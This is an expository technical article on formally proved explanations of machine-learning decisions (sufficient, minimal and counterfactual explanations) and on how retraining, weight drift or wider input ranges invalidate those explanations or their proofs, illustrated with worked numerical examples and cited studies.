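# Keeping proofs about AI explanations valid when the model or its state changes

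## What a proof about an explanation asserts

An explanation of a machine-learning model's decision usually points to parts of the input, such as certain pixels in a photograph or an applicant's income and age. Most explanation methods estimate how much each part mattered. Researchers in a smaller field, formal explainability, instead prove statements about the model, for instance that the applicant's income and age guarantee the decision whatever the rest of the application contains. They use methods from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits.

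A proof about an explanation covers one trained model, one input (or one short run of inputs, for a system that acts step by step) and one stated range of conditions. Operators retrain and replace models, and the conditions around a running system keep changing, so a proved explanation can go out of date. How badly it does so depends on what was proved, which is narrower than most readers of an explanation would guess.

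### Sufficient and minimal explanations

Take a model with three features a, b and c, each between 0 and 1. The model computes the score 4a + 2b + c − 3 and assigns the positive class if the score is above 0. The input (1, 1, 0) scores 3, so the model classifies it as positive.

Now hold a at 1 and let b and c take any values they like. The score becomes 1 + 2b + c, which is lowest when b and c are both 0, and even then it is 1. So a = 1 guarantees the decision by itself, and {a} is a sufficient explanation. In general, write f(x) for the class that model f assigns to input x, and D for the set of admissible inputs. A set S of features is sufficient if

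for every z in D: if zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(x).

Many papers call this an abductive explanation and credit the definition to Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva's *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018). Usage varies a little. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), which lets each feature range over its own interval as in the example, uses the term only for sets with no superfluous features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls any sufficient set a "weak" abductive explanation.

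The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers ask for a minimal explanation, which is a sufficient set S that stops being sufficient if any single feature j is removed. Testing single removals is enough. Fixing more features only shrinks the range of inputs, so every set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient. If removing several features left a sufficient set, removing just one of them would too. In the example, removing a from {a} leaves the empty set. The input (0, 0, 0), which has a score of −3, is a witness that the empty set is not sufficient, so {a} is minimal.

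A decision can have several minimal explanations, and some can be larger than others. With the score 2a + 2b − 1 and the input (1, 1), both {a} and {b} are minimal explanations of the same decision. Boumazouza and colleagues describe a three-feature classifier in which one minimal explanation has two features and another has only one. Finding the smallest explanation is much harder than finding a minimal one. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that for general neural networks it can take exponentially many sufficiency checks, each of which is already NP-hard (no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time). But if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, as the score above does, the number of checks grows only linearly with the number of features. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes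 hard again once features interact, even in groups of bounded size. Most work on neural networks settles for finding a minimal explanation.

The range of values allowed for the free features matters as much as the feature set. Requiring an image classifier's prediction to hold for every possible value of the free pixels is demanding, so many papers consider only inputs near the original. They usually add the condition |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, where ε is a small radius. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency this way, while *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) lets the free features take any value in their domain.

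The choice of range can change the minimal explanation. If no feature of (1, 1, 0) may move by more than ε, the lowest possible score is 3 − 6ε, which stays above 0 as long as ε is below 0.5. No feature then needs to be fixed, so the minimal explanation is the empty set. The minimal explanation over the full range is {a}, which is why an explanation means little unless its range is given.

"The decision" here covers only the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) points out that a sufficient explanation preserves the class but allows the model's confidence to drop. Suppose the example model turns its score into a confidence with the usual logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The original input then has a confidence of about 95 percent, but an input that keeps a at 1 and sets b and c to 0 has only 73 percent. The paper adds a minimum confidence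 to the definition and reports that, for boosted trees (models that sum the outputs of many small decision trees), this makes explanations only modestly larger.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation answers a different question: what would have had to be otherwise? It is a changed input z, close to x, that the model decides differently. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use the plain form, in which any such input within the permitted region will do:

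|zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, and f(z) ≠ f(x).

In the example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a score of exactly 0, which is not above 0, so the model puts it in the negative class. It is also the nearest counterfactual if distance means the largest change to any one feature, since every input with smaller changes keeps a positive score. Running the model once confirms that (0.5, 0.5, 0) is a counterfactual. Showing that no counterfactual is nearer requires a proof, as sufficiency does, because the claim covers every input in a region.

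A witness against a feature set S is also a counterfactual, one that leaves the features in S unchanged. When the range is the full domain, the witness need not be close to the original input, so (0, 0, 0) is a valid witness even though it is poor advice about what to change.

### Importance scores make a weaker claim

The best-known explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, give each feature a number for its influence on the output. Refaeli and colleagues class them as heuristics because they rely on local approximations, sampling or particular assumptions about how inputs vary, and come with no provable guarantee. Even perfect numbers would not show how many of the top-ranked features are needed to guarantee the decision. Compare the example with a second model whose score is 4a + 2b + c − 5. Both models classify (1, 1, 0) as positive, and any ranking based on the weights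 puts a first, b second and c third in both. But in the second model, a = 1 does not guarantee a positive classification, because the score is −1 when b and c are 0. That model needs both a and b.

Two other popular methods, Anchors and SIS, do select a set of features meant to be sufficient, but they check it by sampling. Bassan and colleagues tested their output with a verifier on 100 images from each of three standard collections. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25 percent of the handwritten digits (MNIST), 17 percent of the road signs (GTSRB) and 3 percent of the small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), and those from SIS for 22, 6 and 0 percent. The test is somewhat harsh, because sampling methods aim only for near-sufficiency and a single counterexample in the region fails a set. Still, it shows that sets which pass a sampling check are seldom provably sufficient. Anchors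 was also far faster, taking around a second or less per image, against minutes or hours for the proved explanations.

### The verification query

To prove sufficiency, researchers use a verifier, a program that checks a model's behaviour over a whole region of inputs. In the standard form given by Elsaleh and colleagues, a verification query consists of a region X of inputs and a region Y of unwanted outputs. The verifier determines whether any x in X has f(x) in Y, where f(x) is the raw output before the model picks a class. It returns SAT (satisfiable) along with such an input if one exists, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does.

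For a sufficiency check, X contains the inputs that agree with the original on S and stay within the permitted range, and Y contains the outputs that correspond to a different class. UNSAT means that no input in X produces an output in Y, so S is sufficient. SAT comes with a witness, which is a specific input that does. In the example, the query for {a} fixes a = 1, lets b and c range over [0, 1] and requires a score of 0 or less. The result is UNSAT, so {a} is sufficient.

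The same kind of proof applies to models other than neural networks. Chagas and colleagues write boosted trees as logical formulas, add the fixed features and the negated decision, and use a logic solver to check whether all of these can be true together.

With a linear score, one can calculate the worst case directly from the weights. A neural network is harder because of its activation functions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before and then, in the most common design for verification, applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU neuron has two phases: active, when the sum is zero or more and the neuron outputs it unchanged, and inactive, when the sum is negative and the neuron outputs 0. Once the phase of every neuron is known, the network reduces to one linear formula, no harder than the example. But n neurons with undetermined phases allow up to 2ⁿ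 combinations, and the query is NP-complete, so verifiers try to avoid enumerating them.

### Bounds first, then cases

The first step, bound propagation, takes little compute. It starts with the interval in which each input may lie and computes, layer by layer, an interval that is certain to contain each neuron's value. Bassan and colleagues work through a small network with three inputs. They hold the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron weights the inputs by 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Propagating the intervals through the rest of the network puts the output for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the output for class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 therefore always has the higher output, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

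The intervals are often too wide. Consider a network with one input t between −1 and 1, two neurons that compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), and a score of 1.5 minus their sum. The true score never falls below 0.5, because only one of the neurons can be above zero at a time. But interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately between 0 and 1, so it allows for both being 1 at once. The resulting lower bound of −0.5 is too low to prove that the score is always positive.

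Better bounds help. Linear relaxation, the approach behind a widely used method named CROWN, encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the input, so that dependencies can cancel. In the small network, ReLU(t) never exceeds (1 + t)/2 and ReLU(−t) never exceeds (1 − t)/2. The two limits add up to 1 whatever t is, and the score is at least 0.5. In deeper networks even linear bounds grow loose, and the verifier has to split the problem. Branch and bound does this systematically:

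1. Compute bounds on the output over the current region. If they exclude every unwanted output, close this branch as UNSAT.
2. If they do not, look for a concrete input in the region with an unwanted output. If there is one, stop and answer SAT.
3. If neither step settles the matter, choose a ReLU neuron whose phase is still open and create two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.
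4. Treat each subproblem in the same way. When every branch has closed, answer UNSAT.

Splitting the proof into two cases, based on whether the first neuron of the small network is active, makes even the crude intervals sufficient to complete it. If the neuron is active, t is between 0 and 1, the other neuron outputs 0, and the score is at least 0.5. If it is inactive, it outputs 0, the other neuron adds at most 1, and the score is again at least 0.5.

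A verifier that only computes bounds is sound but incomplete, meaning that everything it certifies is true but it fails to certify some true statements. Branch and bound can settle every query for a ReLU network, given unlimited time. But each further split can double the number of open branches, so in practice the verifier runs out of time on hard queries. De Palma and colleagues therefore model a verifier with three possible results: proved, refuted by a concrete input, or undecided.

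### Freeing features one at a time

The basic algorithm for finding a minimal explanation, as Bassan and colleagues present it, starts with every feature fixed. It goes through the features in some order and checks whether the fixed set would still be sufficient without each one. It permanently frees the feature if the verifier returns UNSAT and permanently keeps it fixed if the result is SAT. The algorithm needs only one pass, with one query per feature.

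In the example, if the search tries to free the features in the order c, b, a, it frees c first, and the score stays at least 3 with a and b fixed at 1. Freeing b as well keeps the score at least 1. Freeing a too would allow (0, 0, 0), so a stays fixed and the result is {a}. If the search had started with a, it would have found (0, 1, 0), with a score of −1, and kept a fixed immediately. That witness would remain valid until the end of the search, because later steps only free more features and so cannot remove it from the region.

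The order in which features are tried makes no difference here, since {a} is the only minimal explanation. But order matters for the score 2a + 2b − 1, where the first feature tried is freed and the other becomes the explanation. A common heuristic is to start with the features to which the output is least sensitive, in the hope of freeing as many as possible.

A minimal explanation rests on two kinds of evidence. Sufficiency is a claim about all the inputs in a region, usually infinitely many, and only a proof can establish it. Minimality is a list of existence claims, one per feature, and each needs a witness. Someone with the witnesses for an explanation with 200 features can recheck its minimality by running the model 200 times. Rechecking its sufficiency requires running the verifier again or checking a stored certificate of its proof.

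When the verifier times out, the algorithm has to count the answer as "not sufficient", as Elsaleh and colleagues do, and keep the feature fixed. The final set is still provably sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because the algorithm has no witness showing that the feature is needed.

De Palma and colleagues show the effect on a small network trained on breast-cancer data with nine features. The verifier proves that the first five features can vary without changing the classification. It finds a counterfactual (an input that is classified differently) for the sixth, times out on the seventh, proves that the eighth can also vary, and times out on the ninth. The explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9, but only feature 6 has evidence that it belongs there. Their alternative is to label feature 7 "unknown" and keep varying it in later queries. The verifier then searches a larger region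 and finds counterfactuals for features 8 and 9, so the explanation becomes 6, 7, 8 and 9. That set is not minimal by the ordinary definition, because the first run had already proved 6, 7 and 9 sufficient, but it lets the reader distinguish the features backed by a counterfactual from the one where the verifier timed out.

### How large a network

One query per feature is a lot when the features are pixels and each query may be exponential. Bassan and colleagues shorten the queries by running them on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and widen the outputs to intervals that certainly contain the original network's outputs, so that any set sufficient for the small network is sufficient for the large one. The reverse does not hold. If the small network yields a witness, they try it on the original, and if it fails there they split some merged neurons and ask again. The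 explanation at the end is the same one that the direct search would have reached, and the average time per image falls:

| Images | Features | Radius ε | Direct search | Merged networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB road signs | 1,024 | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

The digit network has fully connected layers 200 neurons wide, and the other two are convolutional networks with two convolutional layers each. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the explanations still contained 204 of the 784 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the direct search. The proof shows only that the decision stays the same within a tiny radius, when the other 580 or so pixels change by up to 0.01. This is a much weaker claim than "these 204 pixels make it a seven".

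FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation), by Boumazouza and colleagues, aims to reduce the number of queries. Freeing several features together because each passed its own check is unsound. For example, with the score 2a + 2b − 1, either feature can be freed alone, but not both. FAME instead uses linear bounds to calculate how much freeing each feature could reduce the decision's margin in the worst case, and frees any group whose total reduction fits within that margin. In the running example, the margin is 3. Freeing a can reduce it by 4, freeing b can reduce it by 2, and freeing c can't reduce it because c already has its worst value. FAME therefore frees b and c in one step and keeps a fixed. In a real network, the calculated reductions are overestimates. After each batch, the program recomputes them over a region in which only a limited number of further features may vary, which tightens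 the bounds and lets it free more features.

On a small convolutional network for road signs, FAME reached an average of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+, an earlier program that relies on an exact verifier, reached 338 in 185 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but in their own results for a road-sign network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, FAME ended with 333 features and VeriX+ with 313.

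The largest network explained with FAME is ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10 images. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's repeated batches freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, taking about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The paper reports an average of only 241 for the full pipeline, which should free at least as many, and does not explain the difference. With either figure, more than half the image stays in the explanation on average. These explanations are sufficient for the network itself, but they are minimal only relative to the bounds FAME computes, so a sharper verifier might well free more pixels.

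## How a change breaks the explanation or its proof

The sufficiency claim in the running example has five parts: a model f, an input x, a feature set S, an allowed range D and an output c. Written out in full, it is a relation between them:

Suff(f, x, S, D, c) holds if f(z) = c for every z in D with zᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S.

A proof of Suff(f, x, S, D, c) applies to one choice of the five arguments. If the operator later replaces f with a new model f′, the proof remains correct for f, but it does not by itself establish Suff(f′, x, S, D, c), which is a different statement and the one that concerns the running system.

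How much a model change matters depends on what the explanation is for. A person refused a loan in March may want to know why, and only the model the bank used in March is relevant to that, even if the bank uses a different one by June. European law includes duties to explain past decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling about an Austrian customer whom a phone company rejected because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer must receive a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives people a right to an explanation of "the decision taken" with the help of certain high-risk systems. Neither text mentions formal proofs, but a proof about the March model would at least concern the model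 used for the decision. The bank would have to keep that model's parameters, since nobody can rerun the verifier without them.

If a loan applicant asks what to change before applying again in June, the explanation has to be true of the model the lender uses in June. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) describes an applicant who earns £50,000 and whose counterfactual explanation gives £55,000 as the income needed for approval. The explanation is correct about the current model, but by the time the applicant earns £55,000, the lender has retrained the model and it rejects the new application.

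### Which part changed

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) lists compression (pruning weights or storing them with fewer digits), fine-tuning, repair and transfer to a new task among the reasons operators change models. Jiang and colleagues note that research on counterfactual explanations usually considers only new parameters in an unchanged architecture. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tests eight kinds of change, including a new random starting point, resampled or relabelled training data and a different architecture.

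These distinctions don't affect whether the explanation is true, because Suff(f′, x, S, D, c) depends only on the outputs of f′ in the region where the features in S are fixed. They do matter a great deal for the proof. A proof that splits into cases on individual neurons can guide a new proof for f′ if both networks have the same neurons, but after an architecture change there may be no corresponding neurons.

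The allowed range can change while the model stays the same. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives an example from automated driving in which a vehicle on the road encounters images outside the verified range, so engineers enlarge the range and have to prove the safety property again. The input x can also change, as it does constantly in a system that acts step by step, and the old explanation then describes a past situation.

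### Three updates and a wider range

The original score is 4a + 2b + c − 3, the input is (1, 1, 0), and {a} is the minimal explanation of the positive classification. The witness (0, 0, 0) has a score of −3, which shows that a is needed. The table shows the effects of three model updates and one change of range, each applied separately to the original.

| Change | Score of (1, 1, 0) | Lowest score with a = 1 | Score of (0, 0, 0) | Status of {a} |
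|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | −3 | sufficient and minimal |
| Weight of a falls to 2.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −3 | not sufficient |
| Constant rises to +0.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | sufficient, not minimal |
| Weight of a falls to 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −3 | sufficient and minimal |
| b may fall to −1 | 3 | −1 | −3 | not sufficient |

With a weight of 2.8, the model still classifies the input as positive, but a = 1 no longer guarantees it, because (1, 0, 0) scores −0.2. The minimal explanation is now {a, b}. With a constant of +0.5, the score is at least 0.5 on every admissible input, so the model classifies everything as positive. Fixing a still guarantees the result, but {a} is no longer a minimal explanation because the result holds with nothing fixed. The update to 3.5 is a larger relative change than many fine-tuning steps would make, but it leaves the explanation intact because the worst-case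 score was far enough from the decision threshold.

The last row uses the original model. If b can fall to −1, the input (1, −1, 0) scores 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, so {a} is no longer sufficient, even though the weights haven't changed. Fixing b as well as a makes the explanation sufficient again.

Changes of range are more predictable than model updates, because widening or narrowing the range can break only one of the two properties of a minimal explanation: that S is sufficient, or that every feature in S is needed. A wider range still contains every old witness, so each feature is still needed, but the new inputs may break sufficiency. S stays sufficient when the range narrows, since no inputs are added, but a feature may become superfluous if its witness is now outside the range. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves the general form of the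 result for wider ranges: if changing a given set of features can flip the output within some distance of x, it can also do so within any larger distance.

One example is a classifier that outputs 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and otherwise 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the minimal explanation is {x₁} if changes to the input can add up to at most 1, but it includes all three features if the changes are unlimited. The explanation grows once the permitted total exceeds 2, because x₂ + x₃ can then rise above 4 while x₁ stays at 1.

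A constraint on the inputs can also narrow the region, even if the radius stays the same. Suppose the operator of the running example learns that every genuine input has a ≥ 0.8. The lowest possible score is then 3.2 − 3 = 0.2, and the minimal explanation shrinks from {a} to the empty set. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) introduces new definitions for models whose inputs obey such constraints, partly because existing definitions can produce superfluous or redundant explanations.

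### Retesting a stored witness

After an update, the two halves of a minimal explanation also take different amounts of work to recheck. The stored witness w for feature j is an input that agrees with x on every other feature in S but gets a different class from the old model. The operator runs f′ on w once. If f′ still gives x the class c and gives w another class, then S without j is not sufficient for f′, so j is still needed. In the update to 2.8, for example, (0, 0, 0) still scores −3, so the explanation still needs a, even though a alone is no longer enough.

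A failed retest does not show whether a is still necessary, because another input may be a witness. Suppose the stored witness was (0.2, 0.5, 0.5), which scores −0.7 under the original model. An update that raises the constant from −3 to −2 lifts its score to 0.3, so it is no longer a witness. However, (0, 0, 0) scores −2 after the update, so a is still necessary. If the constant instead rises to +0.5, the retest also fails, but no replacement exists, because even (0, 0, 0), the lowest-scoring input, scores 0.5. Witnesses that the old model classifies by a wide margin are better to store, since small updates are less likely to invalidate them.

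Sufficiency has no equally quick retest. The operator can try f′ on inputs that came close to breaking the old claim. In the update to 2.8, one run on (1, 0, 0) refutes the sufficiency of {a}. But passing these tests doesn't confirm the claim for the rest of the region. Linear scores are an exception, because their worst case follows from the weights. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for models with yes-or-no features, checking sufficiency takes polynomial time for linear models and decision trees but is coNP-complete for ReLU networks with hidden layers. For problems in coNP, every "no" has short evidence that can be checked quickly, which here is the witness. Computer scientists widely believe that for coNP-complete problems, some "yes" answers have no such evidence.

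A counterfactual explanation is as cheap to retest as a witness: one run of the June model shows whether £55,000 still leads to approval.

### False explanations and lapsed proofs

When an old proof fails on a new model, the explanation is often still true. The arithmetic inside a verifier shows how this happens.

Once branch and bound has fixed the phases of all the neurons in a branch, what remains is a set of linear constraints whose coefficients come from the network's weights. To close the branch, the verifier has to show that no values satisfy all of them. Kern and Teuber, in *Proof Certificates for Neural Network Retraining*, a research topic proposed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, use this example:

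2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃ = 5
−x₁ − 2x₂ + 5x₃ = −6
x₁, x₂, x₃ ≥ 0

Adding the two equations gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = −1, which is impossible for numbers that are zero or more. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 1), one for each equation, and anyone can check it by doing the addition.

Suppose retraining changes the coefficient of x₁ in the second equation from −1 to −2.1. The sum of the two equations becomes −0.1x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = −1, which x₁ = 10 satisfies with the other variables at zero, so the old certificate no longer proves a contradiction. But adding 1.1 times the first equation to the second gives 0.1x₁ + 1.3x₂ + 0.6x₃ = −0.5, which is again impossible. The constraints are therefore still contradictory and the claim is still true, with (1.1, 1) as a valid certificate. If the coefficient falls to −3 instead, the values (1.6, 0.6, 0) satisfy every constraint, so the branch contains a real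 counterexample and the claim is false. A program that checks the old multipliers rejects them in both cases, so the rejection doesn't show whether the claim is false or only needs a new proof.

Widening the input range can have the same effect. In a small example network from Cheng and Yan, two inputs vary between −1 and 1, and interval arithmetic gives one neuron a range of 0 to 12. The rest of the stored proof relies on that upper bound. If the inputs can rise to 1.1, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 12.4, and the stored proof no longer applies. But these bounds are loose, and an exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2 on the wider range. The bound of 12 therefore still holds, and so does the safety property. Cheng and Yan were proving safety rather than sufficiency, but a sufficiency check uses the same kind of bounds.

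Reusing old intermediate results without checking them is risky. Some exact solvers add "cuts", extra constraints that speed up the search without excluding any valid solution. Cheng and Yan observe that cuts become invalid when the range grows. A solver that kept them could exclude a genuine counterexample and report a false claim as proved.

The explanation can also fail because the prediction it explains has changed. Suppose an update lowers the constant to −7. The input x = (1, 1, 0) now scores −1, so the model classifies it as negative, and there is no longer a positive classification to explain. Yet {a} still passes the usual test, f(z) = f(x), because the score never rises above 0 when a = 1, so every such input is negative, like x. The set is now sufficient for the opposite decision, so it is worth stating the class c in the claim. For counterfactual explanations, Jiang and colleagues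 report that some definitions of robustness to model changes explicitly require the prediction for the original input to stay the same, while others don't.

### When the prediction stays the same

An explanation of a prediction can become false even if the new model makes the same prediction. A single run can confirm that f′(x) = f(x), but the explanation may also depend on how the model classifies other inputs. For example, the models before and after the update to 2.8 both classify (1, 1, 0) as positive, but they disagree on (1, 0, 0). The claim that a = 1 guarantees the decision covers both inputs, so it no longer holds.

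Agreement on a test set is better evidence, but it has the same gap. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that retraining on resampled data changed 4.9 percent of test predictions on average. Even if no test predictions had changed, the models could still disagree on untested inputs, and the features an explanation leaves free often take combinations of values that no test set contains.

If f and f′ agree on every input in D with the features in S fixed, then S is sufficient for both models or for neither. Minimality carries over too if they also agree on the stored witnesses. But someone has to prove that the models agree on the region, which is itself a verification problem. Bassan and colleagues avoid this problem because they build their merged networks so that a feature set sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. Ordinary retraining does not guarantee such a relationship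 between the old model and the new one.

Importance scores can change even when two models agree everywhere. Doubling every weight and the constant in the running example changes no classification, but it doubles the gradient, the rate at which the score responds to each feature, and many importance methods rely on the gradient. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that for any two-class model, another model exists that makes the same classifications everywhere but has almost arbitrary gradients, except close to the boundary between the classes. They also trained networks that differed only in their random starting point or in one training example. On a German credit dataset, models of similar accuracy shared, on average, fewer than two of their five most important features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) suggests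 that choosing a tree-based model over a linear one can also change what a person would have to do to get a different decision, even if both models classify that person identically, though it leaves the consequences for fairness to future work.

A sufficient explanation depends only on which class the model assigns to each input, so it stays valid if the weights change but those classes stay the same. The same change can invalidate its proof, because the verifier works with the weights.

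### Why program edits are easier to re-verify

Software engineers have long reused proofs when a program changes. If a programmer edits one function, the proofs about the other functions still hold as long as the edited one meets the specification they rely on. Ugare and colleagues point out that program edits are often local, while most updates to a neural network change weights in one or many layers. Storing weights with fewer digits can alter nearly all of them. A change in the first layer shifts the bounds in every later layer, while a change only in the last layer leaves the earlier bounds intact. Ugare and colleagues built a program called IVAN that reuses the case splits of an old proof. In their worked example, the same splits suffice for the updated network, but the bound in every case is different.

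Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) note in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that even a small total change in the weights may affect every constraint in the solver's query. They conclude that reusing clauses learned in an earlier run, a standard technique in logic solving, does not suit modified networks.

In the previous section's network with the neurons ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), a solver could learn that the two neurons are never both above zero and use this to skip cases. If an update adds 0.1 to the sum inside each neuron, both neurons equal 0.1 at t = 0, so the learned fact is no longer true. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse such facts as conflict clauses (recorded combinations of neuron states that cannot occur), but only between queries about one fixed network.

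## Explanations proved in advance for a range of models

All the proofs so far concern a single network, so each update reopens the matter. An operator can also do the work before the update, by choosing a set F of models that is likely to contain the next one and proving

Suff(f′, x, S, D, c) for every f′ in F.

After the update, the operator only has to show that the new model belongs to F. F is often the set of all models whose parameters lie within a stated distance δ of the old model's. An explanation that holds for every model in this set is called delta-robust. Membership is easy to check because it only requires comparing the old and new parameters.

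### How much drift the running example can take

Let all four parameters of the score 4a + 2b + c − 3 move by up to d in either direction. With a fixed at 1, the worst case is that the weight of a falls to 4 − d, the constant falls to −3 − d, and b and c are both 0. The score is then

(4 − d) − (3 + d) = 1 − 2d.

So a = 1 guarantees the positive class for every model with d below 0.5. Suppose each update moves each parameter by at most 0.02. After n updates no parameter has moved by more than 0.02n, so the proof covers at least 24 updates. A 25th could bring the total to 0.5 and the score to exactly 0, which isn't positive. The proof may well cover more updates, because updates in different directions partly cancel, so measuring the distance from the proved model is better than counting updates.

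The explanation also stays minimal over this range. The witness (0, 0, 0) scores at most −3 + *d*, so it remains a witness, and *a* is still necessary.

A wider range needs a larger explanation. At d = 0.6 the worst case for {a} is −0.2, so {a} fails for some models. Fixing b as well raises the worst case to 3 − 3d, so {a, b} is sufficient for every model with d below 1. {a, b} is minimal for the range as a whole, because dropping either feature would make it insufficient for some of the models, but it is not minimal for the current model, for which {a} is sufficient.

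Counterfactuals pay in distance instead. Take a rejected applicant at (0.2, 0.5, 0), with a score of −1.2, and the counterfactual (0.6, 0.5, 0), with a score of 0.4. A change in a weight affects the score in proportion to the feature's value, and a change in the constant counts in full, so the counterfactual's score can fall to

0.4 − (0.6 + 0.5 + 1)d = 0.4 − 2.1d.

The worst case stays positive only until d reaches about 0.19, which allows nine updates. If the applicant raises a to 0.8, the worst case becomes 1.2 − 2.3d, which stays positive for 26 updates. But the applicant then has to change a by 0.6 rather than 0.4.

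Parameter distance is a crude measure of whether an explanation still holds. The earlier update that lowered the weight of a to 3.5 falls just outside the proved range, yet {a} remained sufficient.

### Networks with intervals for weights

The worst case is harder to find in a neural network, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) replaces each parameter θᵢ with the interval [θᵢ − δ, θᵢ + δ]. The resulting interval network has the same architecture as the original and returns a range of outputs for each input.

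They measure the distance between two models of the same architecture as ‖θ − θ′‖ₚ, where θ and θ′ are the lists of all the models' parameters. The set Δ of allowed changes contains every change with a distance of at most δ. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any one parameter, as in the running example, and the intervals contain exactly the allowed models. With the Euclidean distance (p = 2), the intervals also include models outside Δ, so the test is stricter than necessary.

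The interval network assigns an input to the wanted class if its whole output range is on the wanted side of the threshold, and to the unwanted class if the whole range is on the other side. If the range straddles the threshold, the result is undefined. A counterfactual is delta-robust if the interval network assigns it to the wanted class. With more than two classes, the lowest output for the wanted class must be at least as high as the highest output for every other class.

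In a two-neuron network from the paper, small weight changes can add up to invalidate a counterfactual. The network's score is max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), and a score of 0 or more means the wanted class. The input (1, 2) scores −1, and (2.1, 2) is a counterfactual with a score of 0.1. If every weight can change by up to 0.05, the weight from x₁ to the first neuron can fall to 0.95. That neuron's missing connection to x₂ counts as a weight of 0, which can become −0.05. The first neuron can then fall to 0.95 × 2.1 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.895, while the second can similarly rise to 2.205. The output weights can change too, so the score can drop to 0.95 × 1.895 − 1.05 × 2.205, or about −0.5. For the counterfactual to stay valid under every such change, x₁ has to rise to about 2.71.

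For larger networks, Jiang and colleagues give the problem to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron j has a value vⱼ and a variable ξⱼ that is either 0 or 1. With weights wⱼₗ from the neurons l of the previous layer, a bias βⱼ and a large constant M, the constraints are

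vⱼ ≥ 0
vⱼ ≥ Σ (wⱼₗ − δ)vₗ + (βⱼ − δ)
vⱼ ≤ Σ (wⱼₗ + δ)vₗ + (βⱼ + δ) + Mξⱼ
vⱼ ≤ M(1 − ξⱼ)

If ξⱼ is 0, the neuron is active and its value can lie anywhere between the lowest and highest possible sums. If ξⱼ is 1, the last line forces the value to 0. The lowest sum uses the lower end of each weight's range because the values vₗ are never negative (the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1). The solver fixes the inputs at the counterfactual's values and minimises the final score. If the minimum is 0 or more, the counterfactual is valid for every model in the range.

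Jiang and colleagues call Δ sound for x if the interval network still gives x its original, unwanted class. Otherwise some allowed model might accept the original application, leaving nothing for a counterfactual to explain. In the running example, the rejected applicant scores at most −1.2 + 1.7d, so Δ is sound up to a d of about 0.7. A counterfactual is "strictly" robust if it passes the test and Δ is sound. They treat soundness as optional, which is reasonable because an applicant mostly cares whether the changed application succeeds. A sufficient explanation that names its class needs no separate soundness condition, because x is among the inputs it covers.

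### Searching for counterfactuals that pass

Jiang and colleagues built two search methods around the test. One is an iterative algorithm that uses any existing method that can trade closeness for confidence. It tests the counterfactual this method produces and generates a more distant one each time the test fails. It stops after a set number of attempts, so it can miss a robust counterfactual even when one exists.

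The other method, RNCE (Robust Nearest-neighbour Counterfactual Explanations), searches the training examples that the model puts in the desired class. It tests them one by one, starting with the nearest to the original input, and returns the first that passes. It can then look for a closer point on the line between that example and the original input. RNCE always finds an answer if at least one training example in the desired class passes.

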